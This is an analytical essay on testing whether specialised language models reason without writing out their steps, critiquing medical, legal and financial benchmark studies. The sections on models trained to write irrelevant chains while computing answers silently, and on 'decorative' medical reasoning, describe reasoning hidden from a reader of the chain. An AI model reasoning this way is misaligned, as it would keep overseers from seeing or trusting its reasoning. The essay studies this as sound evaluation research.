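Using one prompt for both models is fairer than tuning it for the medical one, but the prompt may still suit one of them better. MedGemma failed to give a valid answer in about 0.5% of its replies, while Gemma always gave one, so the required format may have slightly favoured Gemma. The prompt could have favoured MedGemma in other respects. The Clinical-Camel reversal is a good reason to search for each model's best prompt on separate practice questions and see how much of the 6.8-point gap remains.

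It is also unclear what MedGemma had learned. Buskila argues that medical training put knowledge into the model's parameters, and that this worked better than putting knowledge into the prompt. In a second condition, a search program added passages to the prompt from explanations of other exam questions. Gemma's score rose by 0.9 points and MedGemma's fell by 1.9, but either change could easily be due to chance. Gemma may have needed more help with combining the findings in a case than with facts. It is also possible that the passages rarely contained the right facts, or that a model this small couldn't use them. MedGemma's training on exam questions may also account for some of its lead.

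Buskila didn't test chain-of-thought, so MedGemma's 6.8-point lead over Gemma is for direct answers only. If Gemma caught up with chain-of-thought, medical training would have replaced something Gemma can do by writing out its reasoning. If MedGemma stayed about 7 points ahead, training would have raised its direct and chain-of-thought scores equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. On clinical notes, the larger MedGemma and Gemma have nearly equal gaps between the two scores, which fits the second possibility, but exam questions may be different.

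### Legal models under three kinds of prompt

Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, compared legal and general models both with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The models had to sort sentences from Texas criminal judgments into six categories: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and other. For example, a sentence saying that the appellant's only complaint is a lack of evidence belongs under "issue". These are the accuracies, in per cent:

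| Model | Type | No examples | With examples | Chain-of-thought prompt | Chain-of-thought minus no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-54B | Legal | 67.4 | 64.8 | 72.8 | 5.4 |
| law-LLM | Legal | 60.1 | 31.7 | 28.8 | −31.4 |
| SaulLM-7B | Legal | 52.1 | 21.6 | 38.0 | −14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | General | 65.4 | 45.8 | 75.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | General | 56.1 | 49.3 | 54.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

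SaulLM-54B, the top legal model, gains 5.4 points from the chain-of-thought prompt, while Llama, the top general model, gains 10.5. This appears to repeat the hospital's result, but there are several problems with concluding from it that legal training had internalised some legal reasoning.

The paper describes SaulLM-54B's 72.80% with chain-of-thought as "slightly below" its 67.39% without examples, although 72.80% is higher. The error is in the wording, because the paper says in the same sentence that the model benefits from chain-of-thought, and it repeats both figures in a full ranking in the appendix.

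A more serious problem is that the chain-of-thought prompt asks for the label first and the justification afterwards. If the models kept to that order, they chose each label before writing any reasons for it. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning placed after the answer hardly helps. The models labelled whole paragraphs, so their reasons for one sentence might have helped with the next, but that is very different from reasoning about a sentence before labelling it. The prompts also differ in that the one without examples defines the six categories, while the chain-of-thought prompt only lists their names and prescribes a stricter layout. Any of this could have changed the scores, so the differences in the last column don't measure the benefit of written reasoning.

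Several of the scores are also too low to interpret. Facts make up 62.0% of the test sentences, so a program that always answered "fact" would outscore two of the three legal models under every prompt. Gemini has a gap of zero if its scores are taken literally, but its 5.4% is exactly the share of sentences in the "other" category (35 out of 647), which suggests that the scoring program put all of its replies there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble reading Gemini's output.

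In their abstract, Wang and colleagues also credit the legal models with "more stable zero-shot behavior" (zero-shot means without examples). The figures don't support this. They repeated the test only for Llama, and only with the chain-of-thought prompt, so they have no evidence about stability from run to run. Without examples, the three legal models' scores are spread over 15 points, while Llama's and Qwen's are 9 points apart. The legal models weren't more stable when the prompt changed, either. Adding examples lowered law-LLM's score by 28 points and SaulLM-7B's by 30, compared with 20 for Llama and 7 for Qwen. A model that drops from 60% to 29% when the prompt changes isn't stable, although the two smaller legal models did each score highest with the plainest prompt.

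SaulLM-54B's small lead over Llama without examples is no more reliable. In a separate experiment with a slightly different prompt layout, Llama scored 67.2% instead of 65.4%, getting one fewer sentence right than SaulLM-54B. The layout mattered even more with five examples in the prompt, when Llama scored 50.5% in one layout and 65.1% in the other.

Even with clean prompts and scores, the study couldn't have isolated the effect of legal training, because none of the legal models was built on any of the three general ones. SaulLM-54B also has nearly seven times as many parameters as Llama.

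### Familiarity with the task

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on 2,585 labelled sentences, which raised its accuracy to as much as 85.3%. The model probably learned how the annotators used the labels, since it can't have learned much law from so few sentences. The annotators' guidelines put a sentence that cites a rule and applies it to the case under "rule", whereas the prompt without examples defined "analysis" as the application of law to fact. A model that followed the prompt faithfully would get such sentences wrong, however well it reasoned about law.

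Llama gained task familiarity from this practice. A model without it may score badly on a test even if it has the required knowledge and reasoning, because the layout, the labels or the form of the answer is new to it. Specialised models have often trained on questions much like those in the test, so they may beat their base models through familiarity alone.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model some practice before testing it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The practice had two stages:

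1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer and earns a reward for getting it right in the required form.
2. The model practises on the test questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the answers that agree with the majority earn the reward.

One of their tests used hospital cases. The model read a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans, then chose among four diagnoses. The first stage used four solved cases, one per diagnosis. Practice raised the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma from 69.4% to 86%. The general 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma's medical training evidently hadn't prepared it fully for this kind of case file. The two models differ in size, so their gains don't show whether medical training reduced the need for practice.

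The effect was larger in mathematics. Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Those researchers had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's, but the lead almost disappeared after all the models were given practice. In one pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the published scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for the fine-tuned one. After practice, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. Models trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a clear lead, so practice doesn't make all models equal.

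Whether practice only reveals an ability or also creates one is debatable. Wang and Heckel point out that their method uses hardly any correct answers. When models practised on half the questions, they scored nearly the same on both halves, so they hadn't just learned the particular questions. But rewarding the majority answer also trains a model to reach in one attempt what it would otherwise reach by voting across several attempts, which is more than learning a format. The published scores also came from other researchers' set-ups. The fine-tuned Llama scored lower after practice than its published figure, so differences in testing may explain some of the narrowing.

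The method can also fail badly. Without the solved cases, a small Qwen model came to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. Appendicitis was always the majority answer, so training kept rewarding it.

Jeong and colleagues ran a similar check by fine-tuning medical models and their base models on the same training questions. The medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, with an average lead of 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. Medical pretraining therefore gave these models a small advantage on exams, but it appeared reliably only after both models in each pair had been fine-tuned.

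Familiarity with an answer format can change the gap between a model's direct and chain-of-thought scores, as well as the scores themselves. A medical model fine-tuned on single-letter answers has been trained only for the direct condition, so its gap may shrink for that reason alone. To test this, an evaluator can make two copies each of the specialised model and its base model, then train one copy of each to answer with a letter and the other to reason first. If the base model's gap is then as small as the specialised model's, the original difference between their gaps came from training on the answer format. Wang and Heckel asked for written reasoning in their tests, so they measured only chain-of-thought performance.

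This kind of practice is feasible for small models. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, practice and testing on the GSM8K word problems together took 6.6 times as long as testing alone.

### Specialised systems against the best general models

A hospital choosing a system will want to compare a specialised model with the best general one, but the two are often not prompted in the same way. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA with a prompting method called Medprompt. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Medprompt selects solved examples to suit each question, has the model write its own reasoning, and combines several runs with the options in different orders. A specialised model that answers once from a plain prompt lacks these advantages. To learn what medical training adds,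 one would have to test it with the same method.

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, also tested the two kinds of model differently. The models had to decide whether a research abstract reported a link between a given microbe and a given disease. The general models were tested with a plain prompt, with solved examples and with chain-of-thought. The three biomedical models got only the plain prompt, because they can take in less text at once. It is fair to compare the plain-prompt scores, but comparing each model's best score favours the general models, which were tested with more types of prompt. The gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores can't be calculated for the biomedical models, because they weren't tested with chain-of-thought.

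*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised clinical assistants that doctors already use. Nature Medicine published the study in 2026. According to *A surprise in the AI world*, an oncologist's column in The Jerusalem Post, the test consisted of 500 licensing-exam questions, 500 tasks that compared replies with doctors' judgement, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked at work.

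The general models outscored the medical tools on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports exam scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On the 500 open-ended tasks, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

In Nature Medicine's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the study's first version objected to "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but allowed that general models may well score highly on standard tests. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the study is still contested and that independent evaluations of either kind of system are scarce. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026) reported the opposite result: experts rated answers to real clinical questions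 and ranked OpenEvidence first. The two studies' rankings differ even on real questions from clinicians, so the ranking probably depends on which questions the researchers chose and what they asked the raters to judge.

A claim about internalised reasoning depends on how much each system reasoned before it replied, and these scores don't include that information. If a general model ran at high effort and a clinical product gave quick replies, the amount of reasoning could explain the difference between them. If both reasoned at length, the scores wouldn't show what either can do without writing out its reasoning. The products may also differ from the general models in their underlying model, search tools and hidden instructions, so the scores can't show what any medical training contributed. The scores are still useful to a hospital that wants to know which product gives better answers as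 sold.

The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model, to sort financial documents. One of its six tasks is to judge whether a central bank's statement points to a change in interest rates. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for the fine-tuned model and 78.2% for the best general one, OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Both figures come from the companies' own evaluation.

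The general models at first scored much lower, getting only about half the answers right with basic prompts, according to *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report. Their accuracy rose to about 75% with detailed instructions and a three-level scale for documents (important and interesting, important but dull, or unimportant), so most of their original shortfall came from not knowing what Bridgewater wanted. The right answers had never been public, according to the full headline of The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*.

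The fine-tuned model had learned from those answers. Contractors labelled the training documents, and Bridgewater's experts reviewed the labels that differed from a first trained model's output. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a "massive jump" in performance from ordinary reinforcement learning, though the model passed the firm's 80% target only after further changes to the training. This improvement is better evidence of the training's effect than the lead over GPT 5.5, because it compares the same model before and after training. But the model may have improved by learning to reason about markets or by learning the firm's taste in documents. Testing the original Qwen3-235B with the same detailed instructions, both with direct answers and with chain-of-thought, would help to distinguish these explanations.

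## Testing other explanations of a small gap

Suppose the hospital has forced direct answers, let every chain-of-thought reply finish and tested the base model in the same way, and its specialised model still has a smaller gap than the base model. The specialised model may be making medical inferences without writing them down. But it may also have memorised the answers during training, or be using clues in the options to pick them out.

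Memorisation alone could explain the difference between the hospital's gaps of 6 points for the specialised model and 10 for the general one. Suppose the specialised model had memorised the answers to 400 of the 1,000 questions. It would get those right with or without written reasoning, so they would add nothing to its gap. To score 80% without written reasoning and 86% with it, the model would have to answer 400 and 460 of the other 600 questions correctly, or 66.7% and 76.7%. Its gap on those 600 would therefore be 10 points, the same as the general model's.

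### Leaked questions

Exam questions circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training along with their answers. The most direct check is to repeat both conditions on questions written after the model's training cutoff. If the gap is wider on the new questions, memorised answers probably kept it small on the old ones.

Models tend to score lower on newer medical material. On *LiveClin* (2026), a regularly updated set of clinical cases, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set, though the largest fall was 3.99%. The full set includes the later cases, so this comparison understates the difference between earlier and later cases.

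Besides leaks, scores may be lower on later cases because those cases are harder or involve treatments that the model never learned about. The change in the gap is more informative here than the change in either score. A model that lacks a fact usually gets the question wrong in both conditions, whereas losing a memorised answer hurts most when the model must answer directly.

An evaluator without new questions can reword the old ones. This catches a model that has memorised the wording, but not one that has learned the answer to the underlying question. The evaluator can also test whether the model can reproduce the questions. *From Small to Large* gave 12 models only the answer options of 2,576 medical questions and asked them to write each missing question. A judge model decided whether the result matched the original. The models rebuilt between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions, and the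 two MedGemma models rebuilt 15.5% and 17.9%.

On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others. Part of this modest advantage may have nothing to do with leaks. Easy questions are probably also easier to rebuild, and a capable model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options. Leaks evidently don't account for most of these scores, since every model got most of its correct answers on questions it couldn't rebuild.

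The hospital could calculate the gap separately for questions the model can reproduce and questions it can't. If the gap stays small on the questions it can't reproduce, that would be evidence against leaks, but it wouldn't rule them out, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

### Shortcuts in the answer options

A model can use the options to work out the answer even when the question is new to it. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the four options without the question, and it chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on medical ethics, at 46.8%. An option that mentions informed consent is often right, and one that suggests withholding information from the patient is usually wrong.

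Clues in the answer options shrink the gap if the model spots the right option at once. They can also widen it, because a model using chain-of-thought can eliminate options one by one. An evaluator has to remove the options and rerun both conditions to find out which has happened.

In *From Small to Large*, removing the options from multiple-choice questions lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two medical models lost the most: the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma fell by 40.0 points and the 27-billion-parameter version by 37.6. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. If so, some of what looks like internalised medical reasoning in a multiple-choice test would be skill at choosing among answers.

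There are several reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Some questions, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular molar, have no definite answer without their options. The larger MedGemma used about 180 tokens per question without the options and about 1,600 with them. These counts include the prompts, so it isn't clear how much less the model wrote, but shorter reasoning could explain part of its loss. On MedBullets, a set of exam-preparation cases, the smaller MedGemma lost 28.4 points, close to the average. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical models did about as well on open-ended questions as general-purpose Polish ones.

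A less drastic change is to keep the options but replace the correct one with "none of the above". A model that has worked out the answer should notice that it is missing. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), this change lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" 58% of the time when that was the correct answer, and only about 6% of the time when another option was correct. The model therefore had no simple bias for or against the new option, but it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was removed.

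Reordering the answer options is the easiest test to run. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that it cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 38.8 points. That would be a remarkable dependence on position in a model that otherwise scored 77% on medical questions. As with MedGemma's odd results, one would first want to check that the scoring program used the correct answer's new letter.

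### Changing a fact so that the answer changes

A model may have stored a link between a typical description and its answer without having seen the exact question. Rewording the question won't reveal this, because the description stays typical. A stricter test changes one fact so that the right answer changes, for example by giving the metformin patient healthy kidneys.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives another example. The question asks for the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 50 kg patient. The answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If the patient weighs 100 kg instead, the answer becomes 3,000 units, and a model that has memorised "1,500" will get it wrong.

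Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built a large test of this kind, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The changed case keeps most of the original patient's story but replaces the key findings, so that a competing diagnosis becomes correct. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis, if the original was right |
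|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 40.9 | 11.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |

All three models diagnosed the changed patient correctly in 29% of the cases where they had diagnosed the original patient correctly (the middle column divided by the one before it). MedGemma did no better on this measure than Qwen3-32B, a general model, and it kept the old diagnosis more often.

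The models probably hadn't memorised these cases, because the researchers had rewritten structured records as first-person accounts. Chen and colleagues instead blame the models' strong expectations about common patterns. In over a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom.

The test has weaknesses. A language model wrote the changes, and the researchers deliberately started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, which helps explain the low scores. However, four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them sound. GPT-5 was also one of the three models that judged whether the changed cases pointed to the new diagnosis, yet it failed cases in the approved set.

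Several of these models reason in writing before they reply, so their results provide little evidence about direct answers. To study the gap, an evaluator would run the original and changed versions of each case, both with and without chain-of-thought. If the direct score stays high on the changed cases, that is good evidence that the model can reason without writing out the steps. If the direct score falls sharply while the chain-of-thought score stays high, stored answers had been keeping the gap small. If both scores fall sharply, the gap may stay small, but the model isn't reasoning well in either condition.

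*MemoReason* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole documents. It pairs each factual document with a fictitious version made from the same template, so the reasoning stays the same but the model can't recall the answer. Some earlier tests used different questions for real and invented material, so the invented set may have been harder. A test of a legal model could pair a real statute with an invented one of the same structure.

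### Training on reasoning traces

A developer can also test the idea of internalised reasoning by trying to produce it, fine-tuning a model on written reasoning and then checking whether its direct answers have improved.

*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions about social situations in images. In one, a person is drinking while someone else tries to talk to them, and a third person asks whether they are going for the record for longest time without speaking. The model has to choose what the third person means. CoCoT divides the reasoning into three stages: what is visible, what is going on, and which answer fits social conventions.

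The researchers gave GPT-5.2 each training question with its correct answer and had it write reasoning in this form. They fine-tuned two open-weight 7-billion-parameter models on the results and tested them with direct prompts that didn't mention the stages. They report gains of 2.3 to 7.6 points and conclude that the models had internalised the three-stage pattern.

The published scores are less clear. The listed gains range from 1.72 to 5.60 points, and none is 7.6. The 5.60 is listed for a Qwen model whose score rose from 38.52% to 43.12%, which is a gain of 4.60. The model's starting score is also identical to its score on all 1,677 questions, but the researchers held back only 253 for testing the fine-tuned model, so the two scores may come from different sets of questions. A score on 253 questions has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone.

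Even a solid gain wouldn't show that the reasoning traces were responsible. The fine-tuned models had been trained on over a thousand questions from the same collection, so they may only have become familiar with the task. To separate these effects, the developer needs to train a second copy of the model for as long on the same questions, but with only the short answers.

Suppose the original model scores 38%, the copy trained on short answers 42%, and the copy trained on reasoning 43%. Then practice with the questions accounts for 4 of the 5 points gained, and the reasoning for at most 1. If the copy trained on short answers had stayed at 38%, the reasoning would account for all 5. The evaluator would also have to force direct answers, because a model trained on thousands of written steps may write out steps without being asked.

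One of Park and colleagues' results suggests that practice mattered. On their other set of questions, prompting the original Qwen model to write out the three stages lowered its score from 56.5% to 54.8%, but training it on those stages raised its direct score to 58.8%. This improvement would be unlikely if the model had just learned to do silently what the prompt made it do in writing.

### A model known to reason without writing its steps

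A test for unwritten reasoning should detect it in models trained to do it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained such models from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model. Their tasks included finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. Another small model had scored 15% to 18% on these tasks without written reasoning and over 92% with it.

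The researchers replaced the reasoning in each task's 5,000 training examples with reasoning about something else but kept the correct answers. For example, a question about 0s and 1s might come with calendar arithmetic. The trained model writes the irrelevant reasoning and then answers the original question correctly, so it must be doing the relevant work internally while it writes.

The gap is unlikely to reveal this. The model needs the extra forward passes that come with writing but not the words themselves, like the models that benefit from filler tokens. Its accuracy should fall without the writing, and the large gap would wrongly suggest that it depends on written reasoning.

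Liu and colleagues used a related measure called necessity. It compares the probability of the model's answer after its chain (*p*) with the probability when the model writes no chain (*q*):

necessity = (ln *p* − ln *q*) ÷ −(ln *p* + ln *q*)

Necessity is zero if the chain doesn't change the answer's probability, and 0.91 if that probability is 0.9 with the chain and 0.1 without it. The researchers expected this measure to look normal for the model that writes irrelevant text, and they report that it did.

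They detected the unwritten reasoning with a measure called substantivity. It has the same formula, except that *q* is the answer's probability after an irrelevant chain of the same length. An ordinary model does much worse after irrelevant text, but a model that only needs the extra passes does not. In all three tasks, substantivity fell during the training, relative to a model trained on normal reasoning.

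Necessity was close to zero for a different model, which the researchers had trained with the correct answer in the prompt. This model wrote a plausible justification but did not need to reason. These results reverse the usual reading of a small gap, because the model that reasoned silently appeared to depend on writing, while the model that did not need its chain had been given the answer.

Necessity differs from the accuracy gap, though. If an answer's probability is 0.99 with the chain and 0.90 without it, necessity is 0.83, although the model would almost always give the same answer either way. An evaluator who wants to compare necessity with the accuracy gap should also measure accuracy after irrelevant text.

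The trained models are imperfect controls, since the researchers found it hard to induce the behaviour without losing accuracy. They also still write at length, so they aren't suitable controls for a model that reasons within a forced direct answer. A better control for that case would be a model whose developer had gradually removed its written steps during training. If a proposed test doesn't detect unwritten reasoning in such a model, its result on a medical model is weak evidence.

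### Moving hidden states into a direct answer

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for reasoning inside it, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler dots. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states (the numbers each layer passes to the next) from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-answer run. They tested two models on 25 sets of questions on arithmetic, logic, common sense and other subjects.

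1. The model answers a question with chain-of-thought, and the researchers save its hidden states from late layers.
2. They run the same question with a request for just the answer, and put one saved state in place of the last hidden state of the prompt.
3. If the model now answers correctly, they label the saved state "recovering". Otherwise they label it "failed". They repeat this for every token of the chain.
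4. They average the recovering states and subtract half the average of the failed ones. This gives a direction for that question.
5. They run the direct prompt again and turn its last hidden state to point in that direction.

These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Chain-of-thought | 69 | 77 |
| Direct, turned towards the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
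| Direct, turned towards the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

Intervening with the question's own direction raised Llama's direct accuracy by 39 points, to well above its chain-of-thought accuracy. With this intervention, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both directly and with chain-of-thought. On one arithmetic problem, it answered −40 directly and 80 with chain-of-thought, but gave the correct answer, 48, after the intervention.

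The researchers needed the answer key to decide which states were recovering, so each direction already reflects the correct answer and doesn't show that Llama knew it all along. On a yes/no question, a state that merely pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering whenever "yes" is right. The average direction for a task didn't help at all, and neither did a program meant to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt.

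The model also wrote an average of 19 tokens after the intervention, instead of about one. On the arithmetic tasks, Llama wrote 39 to 55 tokens, often including calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". Some of the improvement therefore came from short written reasoning.

The recovering states seem to have something in common beyond the particular answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from failed states and tested it on new questions. Given one of each from the same task, the classifier would rank the recovering state higher about 84% of the time for Llama. But these states come from a run in which the model had been writing out its reasoning. The experiment shows that an intervention can bring out information from such a run or steer the model towards an answer. Llama's ordinary direct answers were still right only 46% of the time.

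### Answers that appear before the chain ends

If a model has its answer early in the chain, the rest may be unnecessary. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) looked for such answers by interrupting chains on competition mathematics problems. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 2,878 tokens per problem. They kept the first tenth of each chain and either let the model continue freely eight times or forced it to answer at once.

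At least six of the eight continuations reached the right answer on 70% of the problems, but the forced answers were right only 34% of the time. Wang and Zhu conclude that models have the answer before they can output it.

A simpler explanation is that the model hadn't finished working out the answer. A free continuation lets it write as much further reasoning as it needs to reach one. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the problems when it started with no reasoning already written, so by this measure one could say that it "knew" most of the answers before writing anything. The forced answers also look like unfinished work. Asked to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, the model gave 50 instead of −50. In a problem that applied the function 2ˣ four times, it gave 4, one of the intermediate values, instead of 256.

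Forcing an answer at every stage of the chain is more informative. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the chains of five open-weight models into tenths and recorded the most probable option after each part. On PhD-level science questions with four options, the models scored 30.8% to 42.3% with none of the chain and 49.0% to 73.1% with all of it. Accuracy rose most steeply in the last 40% of the chain, so most of these answers weren't available early on.

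The researchers also replaced the chains with other text of the same length. On both question sets, the full original chain raised the score by 18 to 33 points compared with using no chain. Random tokens changed the score by about 4 points at most, and a chain from another question usually lowered it. The original tokens in random order raised it by up to 11 points. These models evidently needed the chain's content, unlike the models that Liu and colleagues trained.

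The gap is the difference between the two ends of such a curve, and the points in between show when the answer becomes available. Only the starting point measures ordinary direct answers. On the researchers' other set, with ten options per question, the models scored 40% to 50% at that point, far above the 10% expected from guessing. They could answer many questions without written reasoning, but they may just as easily have recalled the answers as inferred them. A specialised model with a high, flat curve would have a small gap, but so would a model that had memorised the test.

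### Altering medical questions and chains

In August 2026 Xu and colleagues published an audit of chain-of-thought in 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They altered the questions, altered the chains, and left the chains out. They concluded that the reasoning doesn't cause the answer, and their title calls it "decorative".

The changes to the questions reversed a symptom, its severity, or the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the new chain of thought didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide to prevent acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide again.

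Altering the questions usually didn't change the right answer, so this doesn't work well as a changed-fact test. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping that answer was therefore reasonable, and a model that had considered the change without mentioning it and found it irrelevant would also have kept it. The results suggest that the written reasoning is a poor record of what the model took into account, but we can't tell from them whether the model had stored the answer or inferred it.

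The researchers then cut chains short, deleted or reordered steps, and replaced important words, and had each model continue from the altered chain. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points. This is consistent with the models not relying on their chains. But the question was still in the prompt, so the models could also have worked out the answer again, partly in writing.

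Leaving out the chain altogether tests ordinary direct answers and comes closest to the hospital's comparison. Among nine open-weight models, the median gap was −0.4 points, which shows that most of them didn't need chain-of-thought for these questions. Some did much worse with it, including two general models, Llama 3.1 8B (−12.1 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (−10.7).

Small gaps weren't specific to medical training either. The gap was within a point of zero for Med42-8B, a medical model, and for the general models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Many of the questions need only recall, which would keep the gap small for all of these models. To test whether any of them makes medical inferences in its direct answers, one would have to change the questions so that the clinicians agreed on a different answer, and then force the models to answer without writing out their reasoning first.
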